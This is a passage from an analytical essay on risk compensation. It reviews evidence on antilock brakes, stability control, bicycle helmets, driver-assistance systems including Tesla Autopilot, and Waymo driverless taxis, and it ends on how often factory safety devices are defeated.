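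Still, NHTSA looked for such manoeuvres by testing ordinary drivers in a simulator and tracking volunteers on real roads, and found little evidence of them. Panic swerves that end in a fatal crash are very rare, so a few hundred volunteers might never produce one.

#### Faster or closer driving

Evans asked people at technical talks, and many acquaintances, whether ABS had changed their driving. Of the few hundred who answered, none said confidently that they ever drove more slowly because of it, and many said they sometimes drove faster. Evans sometimes did too, and gives the example of a narrow, slushy road beside a deep ditch. He concludes that a rise in average speed is "inescapable". This follows if nobody ever slows down, but the rise could be far too small to matter.

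Evans's other evidence on speed is weaker. In Oregon, owners of the ABS models had 1.60 speeding convictions per non-speeding conviction, compared with 1.36 for owners of the same models without ABS. But the ABS cars were newer, and Evans did not correct for this as he had in his crash study. He advises "the utmost caution". He also cites an experiment in which drivers chose higher speeds with ABS, but it took place on a test track, where they had less to fear.

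In a Canadian insurance study, cars with ABS had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost barely changed. Faster driving could explain this, but so could ABS preventing many small collisions while adding a few serious crashes in which the car leaves the road.

The crash types count against compensation as the main cause. ABS helped most in avoiding the car ahead, but drivers should have lost much of that advantage if they followed more closely or drove faster in the rain. Fatal run-off-road crashes on dry roads rose by only 4%, which could be chance. Compensation would explain these results only if drivers took their extra risks mainly in wet bends. Some may do so, and speed matters more for staying on a bend than for a short stop in traffic. But compensation should persist or grow as drivers learn what their brakes can do, and the increase in run-off-road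 crashes got smaller.

NHTSA's projects after 1995 found little sign that ABS made drivers more aggressive. Its research included a licence-plate study (NHTSA, 2001) that looked specifically for behavioural adaptation. These projects do not rule out a change as small as the 1% Evans considers.

#### Different drivers or different cars

Riskier drivers might have bought cars with ABS, or carmakers might have added ABS in the same year as a bigger engine. Kahane and Dang compared cars of the same make and model, which limits the first problem but not the second. But some models had ABS as standard and then dropped it, so their older cars were the ones with ABS. Run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads were more common with ABS in that group too. A trend towards sportier cars can't easily explain an increase found both in models that added ABS and in models that dropped it.

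In 2009, fifteen years after the agency first reported the problem, Kahane and Dang wrote that they were still "unable to provide a convincing explanation". The most likely explanation seems to be that drivers could still steer while braking hard, and that some misused the pedal in the early years. Risk compensation seems to have added a smaller effect, which nobody has measured.

### Correcting for who buys the equipment

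Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reach a conclusion much closer to Peltzman's. They used data on individual drivers because, in national or state totals, the effect of a device can be confused with the kind of people who have it. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and ABS, which makes the equipment look better than it is in a simple comparison. The German insurers suspected the opposite, that riskier drivers were buying ABS, so the direction of selection can't be assumed.

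After allowing for this, they found that neither device made accidents or injuries less likely. Their explanation, reported in Purdue News' *Study* (2006), is that the equipment may encourage more aggressive driving.

Most other research also finds no large benefit from ABS. But the lack of a benefit doesn't show that people drove more aggressively, so that explanation goes further than the evidence. Even a randomised trial would need thousands of crashes to detect the 6% reduction that NHTSA reported, and correcting for who bought the equipment adds uncertainty. The airbag result is also odd if drivers were compensating, because in Oslo closer following was associated with ABS, not airbags.

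### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the same hardware as ABS but also compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car begins to slide, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back into line. ABS acts only when the driver brakes, while ESC and some later automatic braking systems can act before the driver has noticed any danger.

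Its effect on crashes was large. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation compared vehicles that had both ESC and ABS with vehicles of the same makes and models that had only ABS:

| Change in fatal crashes with ESC | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −14% | −28% |
| Running off the road | −36% | −70% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −19% | −34% |

Cars with both ABS and ESC should have about 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with neither, since 1.09 × 0.64 is about 0.70. The United States required ESC on all new cars and light trucks from September 2011, which effectively put ABS on them too.

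These are early estimates from crashes up to 2004, when ESC was still most common on expensive cars, and they already include any compensation that took place. We can't calculate the offset from them because there is no separate engineering estimate to compare them with, but they do limit how much compensation could matter. If light-truck drivers had responded to ESC by running off the road 10% more often, the system would have had to prevent about 73% of such crashes to produce the observed 70% reduction, an offset of only about 4%.

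ESC also makes the steering explanation for ABS more believable, because it corrects the sideways slide that ABS leaves to the driver and is most effective against the crashes that ABS had made more common. A designer who had blamed reckless drivers for the disappointing results of ABS might have tried warnings or penalties, and would have missed a technical fault that engineers could fix.

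## Testing behaviour directly: helmets

Researchers studying brakes and seat belts have mostly inferred drivers' behaviour from crashes. A bicycle helmet goes on and comes off in seconds, so researchers can watch the same person ride with and without one. They can also measure how much room passing drivers leave the rider.

Arguments about helmets often mix up four questions: whether a helmet protects the head in a crash, whether its wearer rides differently, whether other road users treat the wearer differently, and whether a helmet law changes who cycles. Scientific American's *Strange but True* describes a 2006 review in which Dorothy Robinson examined places in Australia, New Zealand and Canada where laws had sharply increased helmet use. She found no significant effect on head injuries. Robinson suggested that helmets are not designed for many collisions with motor vehicles, that wearers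 may take more risks, and that drivers may take less care around them. Any of these could explain the result, but only the second is risk compensation by the wearer.

### Protection in a crash

The statisticians Jake Olivier and Prudence Creighton combined 40 studies of about 64,000 injured cyclists. According to Crikey, an Australian news site, they found that helmet wearers had 51% lower odds of a head injury, 69% lower odds of a serious one and 65% lower odds of a fatal one. A fall in the odds overstates the fall in risk when an injury is common. But even if a helmet prevents only half of serious head injuries, wearers would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit.

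Helmets don't protect the body below the neck, so injuries there are a good place to look for risk compensation, much as pedestrian deaths are for seat belts. If helmets halved the risk of serious head injury in a crash but wearers crashed 10% more often, wearers would have 45% fewer serious head injuries instead of 50% fewer, and 10% more broken arms and legs.

Olivier and Creighton studied people who had already crashed, so their data can't show whether helmets affect the chance of crashing. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of such analyses, reports that Olivier and Creighton also adjusted for a theoretical amount of risk compensation and got nearly the same odds. This shows only that their estimate of how much helmets protect is robust, though the review presents it as a sign that compensation does not exist. The review also says it remains unclear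 whether changes in behaviour increase or reduce injuries.

### Riding downhill with and without a helmet

*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, 2011) reports an experiment in Oslo in which 35 cyclists rode 0.4 km downhill with and without a helmet. People who used their own helmets rode more slowly and felt less safe without them. Those who did not normally wear a helmet rode at about the same speed either way.

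Fyhri and Phillips found the same pattern in 2013. They had 27 cyclists ride one-handed to make any effect of the helmet larger. Cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, and their heart rhythms suggested more mental strain. Those who didn't normally wear helmets showed no change.

Both teams treated these results as support for risk compensation. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) reply that the effect is in the wrong direction, since slowing down after taking a helmet off doesn't prove that putting one on makes people speed up. Their logic is right, but a regular helmet user who rides faster with one than without is still doing what the theory predicts.

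The bigger problem is that nobody knows how fast these people rode before they owned a helmet. Suppose a woman now rides at 24 km/h with her helmet and 22 km/h without it. She may have ridden at 22 km/h until the helmet made her bolder, or she may always have ridden at 24 km/h and now feel nervous without a helmet because she isn't used to riding without one. A short trial gives the same result in both cases.

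Non-users have the opposite problem, because a helmet they have just put on may feel strange rather than safe. In *Risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets*, Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018) gave 31 non-users time to get used to wearing one. Each person rode 2.4 km downhill with and without a helmet, cycled elsewhere in the helmet for one and a half to two hours, and then repeated both runs. The researchers randomised the order of the runs.

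After the break, the two speeds differed by 0.32 km/h on average, with a margin of error of about 1.2 km/h either way. This is good evidence against a large immediate response, but a small one could still matter, because a cyclist who speeds up from 25 to 26.5 km/h has 12% more kinetic energy in a crash. The results from before the break are harder to use because the published average lies outside its own margin of error.

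Two hours may also be too short to form a habit, and Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) call for trials in which people wear a helmet for several weeks. But Streff's go-kart experiment suggested that people feel safer mainly by contrast with being unprotected. If so, the effect should be strongest on the first few rides, and the Oslo non-users didn't show it then either.

### Do fast people choose helmets?

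Messiah, Constant and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Compensation*, followed cyclists in Bordeaux for much longer. They studied people who had borrowed a bicycle for at least four months, and randomly gave some a free helmet, some a brochure promoting helmets, some both and some neither. Cameras at five places then made 2,621 recordings of 587 cyclists. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at about the same speed either way. The researchers called the difference among men moderate risk compensation, too small to cancel the helmet's protection.

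But the Bordeaux team randomised only who received a free helmet, and people then chose whether to wear it. Helmets appeared in only 99 recordings, of at most 39 people. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) suggest that a man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and wear one for a faster ride at the weekend. The Bordeaux team also had no record of how fast the helmet wearers had ridden before.

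Comparing everyone offered a free helmet with everyone else would avoid this problem, but too few people wore the helmets for an effect to be easily detected. Even if a helmet made each wearer 2.4 km/h faster, the average speed of the groups offered one would have been only a little over 0.1 km/h higher.

A German study supports the explanation about weekend rides. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, used sensors and cameras to record 3,416 trips by 76 cyclists over four weeks. The cyclists wore helmets on 56% of trips. They rode faster on those trips, but they also rode further, and helmets had no effect on speed once the analysis allowed for trip length and other factors. Some compensation could still go undetected if feeling safer encourages people to take longer rides.

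*Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* compared 142 skiers who described themselves as risky with 386 who described themselves as cautious. Far more of the risky group skied fast or very fast (65% against 38%), but they were about as likely as the cautious group to wear a helmet (96% against 95%).

The study also found no link between helmets and torn knee ligaments. This is a sensible test because a helmet can't protect a knee, so if wearing one made people take more risks, helmet wearers should injure their knees more often. However, only 24 of these skiers had no helmet, which is too few to show whether helmets make people ski faster or get hurt more often.

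### What the reviews add

Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. They judged that 18 did not support risk compensation, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Ten studies found safer behaviour among helmet wearers.

The one-sided count is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these studies compared people who wore helmets with different people who didn't. In San Francisco, for example, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, compared with 55% of those without helmets. A survey of schoolchildren in several countries found that those who didn't wear helmets scored higher on a scale covering smoking, drinking, bullying and skipping school. Selective recruitment would produce both results, so neither shows whether wearing a helmet changes a person's behaviour.

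Of the 23 studies, only the three from Oslo measured the same people without and then with a helmet. The review counts all three against risk compensation, although the researchers who ran two of them thought their results supported it. Olivier is also a co-author of the review. He has a long-running dispute with Ian Walker, whose laboratory produced both of the studies that the review counts in favour of risk compensation.

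Esmaeilikia and colleagues also suggest that helmets work better than crash studies indicate, because wearers ride more carefully. This follows only if wearing a helmet makes people more careful. If instead careful people choose helmets and also have milder crashes, crash studies will exaggerate the protection helmets give.

An Australian report that the review mentions but does not count among its 23 studies is more useful than most of them. Observers in New South Wales watched cyclists before and after the state made helmets compulsory. Helmet use among people aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77%, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often. Most of the new wearers had not started by choice, so selective recruitment is less of a problem. But the report had no comparison region, some riders may have given up cycling, and obeying traffic rules does not rule out riding faster.

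### A helmet that protects against nothing

Gamble and Walker avoided the problem of cycling habits by giving people a helmet for a reason unrelated to cycling. They randomly assigned 80 adults at the University of Bath to wear a bicycle helmet (39 people) or a baseball cap (41 people), and told them it was there to hold an eye tracker, which actually recorded nothing.

Participants then played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money. Each balloon was set to burst at a random press between the first and the 128th, and players who reached that press lost the money for that round. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed 40.4 times on average and people in caps 31.1 times, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire (23.2 against 18.8 out of 40), but the groups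 did not differ in anxiety. Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing a helmet unconsciously reminds people of safety, and that this makes them more willing to take risks of any kind.

The best strategy in this game is to stop after 64 presses, so both groups were too cautious. Someone who always stops at 31 will earn the equivalent of about 23.5 presses per balloon on average, and someone who always stops at 40 will earn about 27.5. Taking more risk therefore raised the helmet group's expected earnings, so it isn't obvious that the group behaved badly. Not every risk a cyclist might take has a similar benefit.

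Radun and Lajunen raise several other problems in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*. The experimenters knew the purpose of the study and fitted the headgear themselves, so they could have conveyed what they expected. If the participants were Bath students, some may have heard of Walker's well-publicised research on helmets. The sensation-seeking questionnaire is supposed to measure a stable personality trait, yet the groups differed more on it than on the game.

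One possible reason is that the helmet group happened to contain more thrill-seekers. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but Gamble and Walker gave the questionnaire only after fitting the headgear, so they couldn't check whether the groups already differed.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat and explain the result with 40 people in Germany. Participants chose between two real-money gambles with the same average payout. One always paid either 11 cents or nothing, while the other varied from nearly as risky to very safe (5 or 6 cents).

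People in helmets did not take more risks overall than people without them, and the two groups scored almost the same on sensation seeking. But people in helmets chose the riskier gamble about half the time, however safe the alternative was. When the alternative was safest, they chose the riskier gamble 49% of the time, compared with 26% for people without helmets. They also had weaker theta waves, a brain signal that the researchers associate with cognitive control, the ability to keep one's actions in line with a goal.

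Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a helmet makes people less sensitive to differences in risk. They may be right, but this is a new finding from a small experiment and not a replication. The strength of the brain signal did not predict how often a person chose the risky gamble. The helmet group also wore a shower cap and a helmet over the electrode cap, while the control group wore only the electrode cap, so discomfort or distraction could have affected the helmet group's choices.

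These experiments can show that a helmet can influence decisions, but no one can convert balloon presses into crashes. Gamble and Walker say that the result would need repeating in real settings, and they don't claim that the effect would cancel a helmet's protection. They suggest that the Oslo non-users behaved differently because they were doing something physical and knew they were riding both with and without a helmet. But ordinary cyclists also know when they are wearing a helmet, so the Oslo experiments are probably a better guide to how people ride.

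### How much room drivers leave

Other road users can respond to a helmet even if its wearer does not. For research published in 2007, Walker rode about 320 km through two English towns in street clothes, wearing a helmet on only some rides (Route Fifty, 2018). Hidden sensors measured how closely vehicles passed him. Across 2,355 overtakes, drivers came 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet.

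According to Scientific American's *Do Helmets Attract Cars to Cyclists?*, a truck and a bus hit Walker during the study, both times while he was wearing a helmet. He wore it for about half of the overtakes, so by chance both collisions would happen with the helmet on about one time in four.

In *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, Olivier and Walter (2013) re-analysed Walker's data. He had ridden close to the kerb, where drivers left more room, more often without the helmet than with it. When they allowed for this, and for the town and the size of the vehicle, the difference in passing distance fell to 5.8 cm but was still statistically significant.

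Olivier and Walter then argued that such a difference doesn't matter, because most drivers left much more than the one metre that safety advice often recommends. They counted passes closer than one metre, which made up 5.2% of overtakes with the helmet and 4.1% without, and found no significant difference. They also tried other definitions of a close pass:

| A close pass means less than | Odds of a close pass with a helmet, relative to without | 95% margin of error |
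|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33 to 3.11 |
| 1 m | 1.13 | 0.76 to 1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| 2 m | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, rightly object that sorting overtakes into close and not close discards most of the information and leaves too few close passes to detect an effect. Only about 110 drivers passed within a metre. By Olivier and Walter's own calculations, reliably detecting a 22% increase in the odds of passing that close would require around 14,000 overtakes.

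Olivier and Walter also say, mistakenly, that Walker's large sample made a false positive more likely. A large sample makes small real differences easier to detect, but the chance of a false positive stays at 5% under the usual test.

Walker and Robinson put the unadjusted difference at 0.23 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 37 cm. With that spread, if passing distances follow a bell curve and every driver moved 5.8 cm closer, passes within a metre would rise from 4.1% to about 5.7% of overtakes, an increase of roughly 40%. Both this increase and no change are within the margin of error in the table, so the data can't rule out either.

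If collisions with overtaking vehicles rose by 40%, a helmet that prevented half of serious head injuries would still leave the wearer with 30% fewer of them from those collisions, but with 40% more injuries of other kinds. The true increase in collisions is probably smaller, because a driver who never notices the cyclist can't respond to the helmet.

The helmet may not have caused the difference. Walker was the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing it. Radun and Lajunen suggest that he might have turned his head more often when bareheaded, which could have made drivers give him more room because they expected him to turn. They admit this is speculation. A study with several riders who didn't know its purpose would answer the objection.

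### Helmet laws and who keeps cycling

A helmet law can change injury figures by changing who cycles, even if riders and drivers behave as before. Robinson's doubts about such laws are not generally shared. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries*, a 2024 study from an Oslo trauma centre, cites evidence that the laws reduce head injuries and that any fall in cycling shrinks over time. According to the 2023 review, cycling may decline after a law but does not necessarily stay lower for long.

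Suppose helmets prevent half of head injuries and a law raises their use from 25% to 77%, as in New South Wales. Head injuries should fall by about 30% if people cycle as much as before. If a fifth of cyclists also stop cycling, and they are typical of the rest, head injuries fall by 44% and injuries below the neck fall by 20%. Looking only at the total number of head injuries would then overestimate the protection helmets give, and the fall in other injuries could hide some riskier riding. Researchers therefore need to know how far people cycle as well as how many get hurt.

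The people who give up cycling may not be typical, however. If 50 cyclists ride at 15 km/h and 50 at 21 km/h, their average speed is 18 km/h. If 20 of the slower ones then stop cycling because they dislike helmets, the average rises to 18.75 km/h, although nobody rides faster. A roadside observer could easily mistake this for risk compensation, and would need to follow the same riders before and after the law changed to avoid the error.

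## Checking systems that do part of the driving: driver assistance

Unlike a bicycle helmet, driver assistance takes over part of the user's task, so drivers can respond by doing less themselves. Whether they do depends largely on how much of the driving the system handles and for how long.

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. Lane-departure and blind-spot warnings also leave ordinary driving to the driver. Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed for long stretches, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist work this way.

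Hedlund's conditions suggest that drivers will respond only weakly to automatic emergency braking, because most of them rarely feel it. Partial automation meets all four conditions, and the obvious response is to pay less attention. Drivers notice the system constantly, it removes most of their work, they have a phone within reach, and usually nobody stops them from picking it up.

Inattention can cancel the benefit of even a very effective system. Suppose an attentive driver fails to deal with one hazard in 1,000, and an automated system fails with one in 100. If the driver catches the system's failures as reliably as other hazards, only one hazard in 100,000 leads to a crash. If the driver is looking at a phone and misses one failure in ten, the rate is back to one in 1,000, the same as without the system. This requires the driver's error rate to rise a hundredfold, which looking away can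 cause but driving a little faster never would. The same arithmetic applies to people supervising AI agents.

### Fewer crashes in Texas

The best evidence on emergency systems in everyday use comes from Texas. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) combined records of all vehicles registered in the state from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. Their data include cars that never crashed, which avoids the main problem Maheshri and Winston had found in studies of crash records.

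They compared trim levels, the more and less expensive versions of the same model. Acura's MDX, for example, got driver assistance on its top trim in model year 2015 and on its middle trim in 2018. The equipment included emergency braking, lane departure warnings, blind-spot systems and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If top-trim cars from 2015 crash less than those from 2014, and middle-trim cars show no such improvement, the new equipment is a likely reason.

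Where this equipment was available, cars had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third, although given the standard error, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 50%. Fatal accidents involving several vehicles hardly changed, with a margin of error from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

These figures, like those for electronic stability control, already include any change in how people drove, so we can't calculate an offset from them. The result isn't explained by people driving less, since the data rule out a fall of more than 4% in distance driven.

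The method assumes that buyers of a higher trim in the first year it had the equipment did not differ systematically from buyers of that trim in other years. Maheshri and colleagues checked this with marketing data on more than 200,000 owners. Buyers who chose these trims once the equipment arrived were slightly more likely to be male, married and educated, but most differences were below 5%. Households that adopted the equipment early had crashed about as often beforehand as those that adopted it later.

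These checks are helpful, but marketing data don't measure caution, and an attempt to predict accident rates from the owners' characteristics worked poorly. There are two other weak points:

- Higher trims could also have better headlights, night vision and extra airbags. Maheshri and colleagues find the long list of extras reassuring, because it means that people had many reasons to choose a higher trim. But if a carmaker added better headlights in the same year as emergency braking, the method credits driver assistance with the benefit of both.
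- The published equation counts accidents for each type of car but has no term for how many of those cars were on the road. The study found no increase in the share of higher trims when the equipment arrived. A decrease would be the real problem, because fewer cars have fewer accidents.

Insurance data show a similar pattern. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with emergency braking, and up to 39% fewer for cars with a larger bundle of features. Earlier research found 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths are a weaker test of risk compensation here than with seat belts, because the brakes can respond to pedestrians, which could hide some riskier driving.

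Maheshri and colleagues calculate that driver assistance equipment cut Texas road deaths by only 1.9%, because it was available on only about 15% of registered vehicles by 2018. Actual deaths rose by 19.5%, mainly because people drove about 20% more miles, so state totals would not have shown the benefit.

### More speeding tickets in Israel

Some drivers may go faster with driver assistance even if they crash less overall. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched Israel's 2018 speeding tickets to 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. They studied three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of the lane, get too close to the car ahead, or come near a pedestrian or cyclist. Models with one of these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, distance driven and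 broad type of car.

Vertlib and colleagues then added parking tickets as a sign of how willing a car model's drivers were to break rules. The link between warning systems and speeding appeared only in car models with parking tickets, and it was stronger the more tickets a model had. They conclude that the systems mainly affect drivers who are already prone to violations.

This is much weaker evidence than the Texas study. Cars with warning systems are probably newer and more powerful, and the analysis adjusted for neither age nor power. It also used each model's total parking tickets instead of tickets per car, so some models that seemed prone to violations may just be popular. Still, the two studies don't contradict each other. Drivers can get more tickets and still be safer if the warning system prevents more crashes than the extra speed causes.

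### Attention during the first month

The Texas study examined equipment that did not include continuous steering, so it doesn't settle what happens with partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied partial automation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending people cars for a month and recording them.

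IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. On motorways they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than with it off. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, with little change.

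The same people drove with and without the system, but they chose when to turn it on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may wait for an easy stretch of road to switch on Pilot Assist, so the system may partly be shifting distraction from one part of the trip to another. Such shifting can't easily explain why the first two groups became more distracted over time. Growing trust in the system is a better explanation, though the drivers may also have been getting used to the car.

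### Learning what satisfies the sensor

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders, and drivers adapt to those too. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for four weeks. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel by measuring small turning forces, and at the time it did not use the car's driver-facing camera for this.

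If the sensor detected nothing for a while, the car displayed a message requesting that the driver turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence just by nudging the wheel or turning a control dial.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. Their behaviour changed quickly:

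| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. Around the reminders, they were spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week. A designer who looked only at the second and fourth rows would miss this and think the drivers had become more attentive.

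The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. Drivers could satisfy it without looking at the road. About half of the first-stage reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. In 126 cases, drivers cleared the reminder with a knee or another part of the body.

Mueller and colleagues regard the lockouts as an effective deterrent, but one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the drop over the month mostly reflects that driver's learning. The study also examined behaviour only within about ten seconds of a reminder. It is good evidence that people learn the timing, but not of whether they were less attentive over whole trips, or whether many short lapses are more dangerous than a few long ones.

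Some drivers go further and buy devices that make a steering-wheel sensor register hands when nobody is holding the wheel. Using one defeats the safeguard, much as the machine operator in South Kirkby defeated her interlock. These devices are hard to count because a car fitted with one gives few reminders, and its records look like those of a car with an attentive driver. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better check than a wheel sensor, but people can look at the road while thinking about something else.

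### The Autopilot recall

American regulators reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot from crash reports. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, the data were insufficient or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

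- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The agency found that driver misuse Tesla could have foreseen apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. It blamed the combination of a "weak driver engagement system" and automation that did much of the driving, which encouraged drivers to trust it.

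Fewer than half of the 467 crashes are clear cases of drivers not watching the road. Drivers who accidentally switched off the automatic steering may have been paying attention but misunderstood which mode the car was in, and that mistake isn't risk compensation. We also can't tell from the investigation whether Autopilot raised or lowered the overall crash rate, because the report doesn't compare crashes per mile with and without it.

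Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the changes included suspending drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for driving. Tesla had updated almost 99% of the cars by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026).

That figure shows that the software reached the cars, but not that drivers now watch the road. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether the remedy worked, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds. FI Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reports that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. A safeguard against misuse is unlikely to work well if the people most likely to misuse the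 system can turn it off.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. According to Axios, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in spring 2026 that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, had contributed to two fatal crashes. The board called for stricter standards and better driver monitoring. NHTSA was also stepping up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.

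In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified more deaths in federal records, parts of which the public cannot see. A record that Autopilot or FSD was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that the driver had stopped paying attention.

### What changes without a driver

A driverless car has no driver who could become inattentive. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. They excluded motorways, where the taxis did not operate, and counted only Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

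Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The difference was much larger for crashes the cars could control:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

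In two-vehicle crashes, two Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead and 13 were hit from behind. The 40% reduction in being hit from behind could be chance, but there is no sign of the increase that Evans found for cars with antilock brakes. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a similar pattern, with front-to-rear crashes 44% below the human benchmark and crashes at junctions 96% below. Teoh and colleagues judged that the driverless car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, so most of the remaining danger seems to come from other people.

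We shouldn't credit the whole 68% to removing the driver. Waymo's cars have expensive sensors and operate in limited areas, and nearly half of their crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers also had to judge which crashes someone would have reported. But they counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and people don't report about half of their crashes, so the comparison may well understate the driverless cars' advantage.

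Removing the driver also removes someone who might have caught the system's mistakes. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the car has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot brake or steer in the usual way if the software makes a mistake. The same mistake can also affect a whole fleet. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was examining Waymo's software fix for school-bus violations, in an investigation that covers 2,895 vehicles.

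People who share the road with driverless cars can still adapt to them. Drivers may follow more closely or cut in front if they learn that a robotaxi always gives way, and pedestrians may step out more readily. The crash data are too sparse to detect this. Waymo's cars had only three of these crashes with cyclists, so their rate could be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times it.

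Passengers can adapt too. Of the 33 occupied Waymo cars that crashed, five had at least one person who wasn't wearing a seat belt. There is no comparable figure for ordinary taxis, so we can't tell whether those people felt safer without a human driver or would have left the belt off anyway. Total miles driven could also rise, because cheap robotaxi rides may lead people to travel more and because robotaxis sometimes drive empty, as nearly half of those in these crashes were. If total miles rose, a crash rate 68% lower per mile would reduce total crashes by less than 68%, even if nobody on the road became less careful.

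## How often operators defeat safety devices, and what has followed

Defeated safeguards in factories are as hard to count as the gadgets that fool a steering-wheel sensor. An operator can often put a guard back before the inspector reaches the machine, and accident statistics rarely record whether the safeguards were working. Researchers have therefore mostly asked safety experts how often devices are defeated. The experts' estimates range from about one device in seven to more than one in three.

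### The German estimate of 2006

The most quoted figures come from a study of metalworking machines by Germany's accident insurers. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that experts judged 14% of protective devices to be permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. The experts also attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to defeated devices. Later accounts sometimes swap the first two figures, which makes permanent defeat look more common than the experts estimated.

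The researchers collected 940 short questionnaires in 2004, mostly at the insurers' training centres, rather than counting defeated devices. Inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 insured metalworking firms would have tied up the inspectors for years, according to the full report, which DGUV hosts. About 65% of the questionnaires came from inspectors or companies' own safety specialists, and the rest from other people attending courses. Respondents estimated what percentage of protective devices people had defeated, and the researchers averaged the answers.

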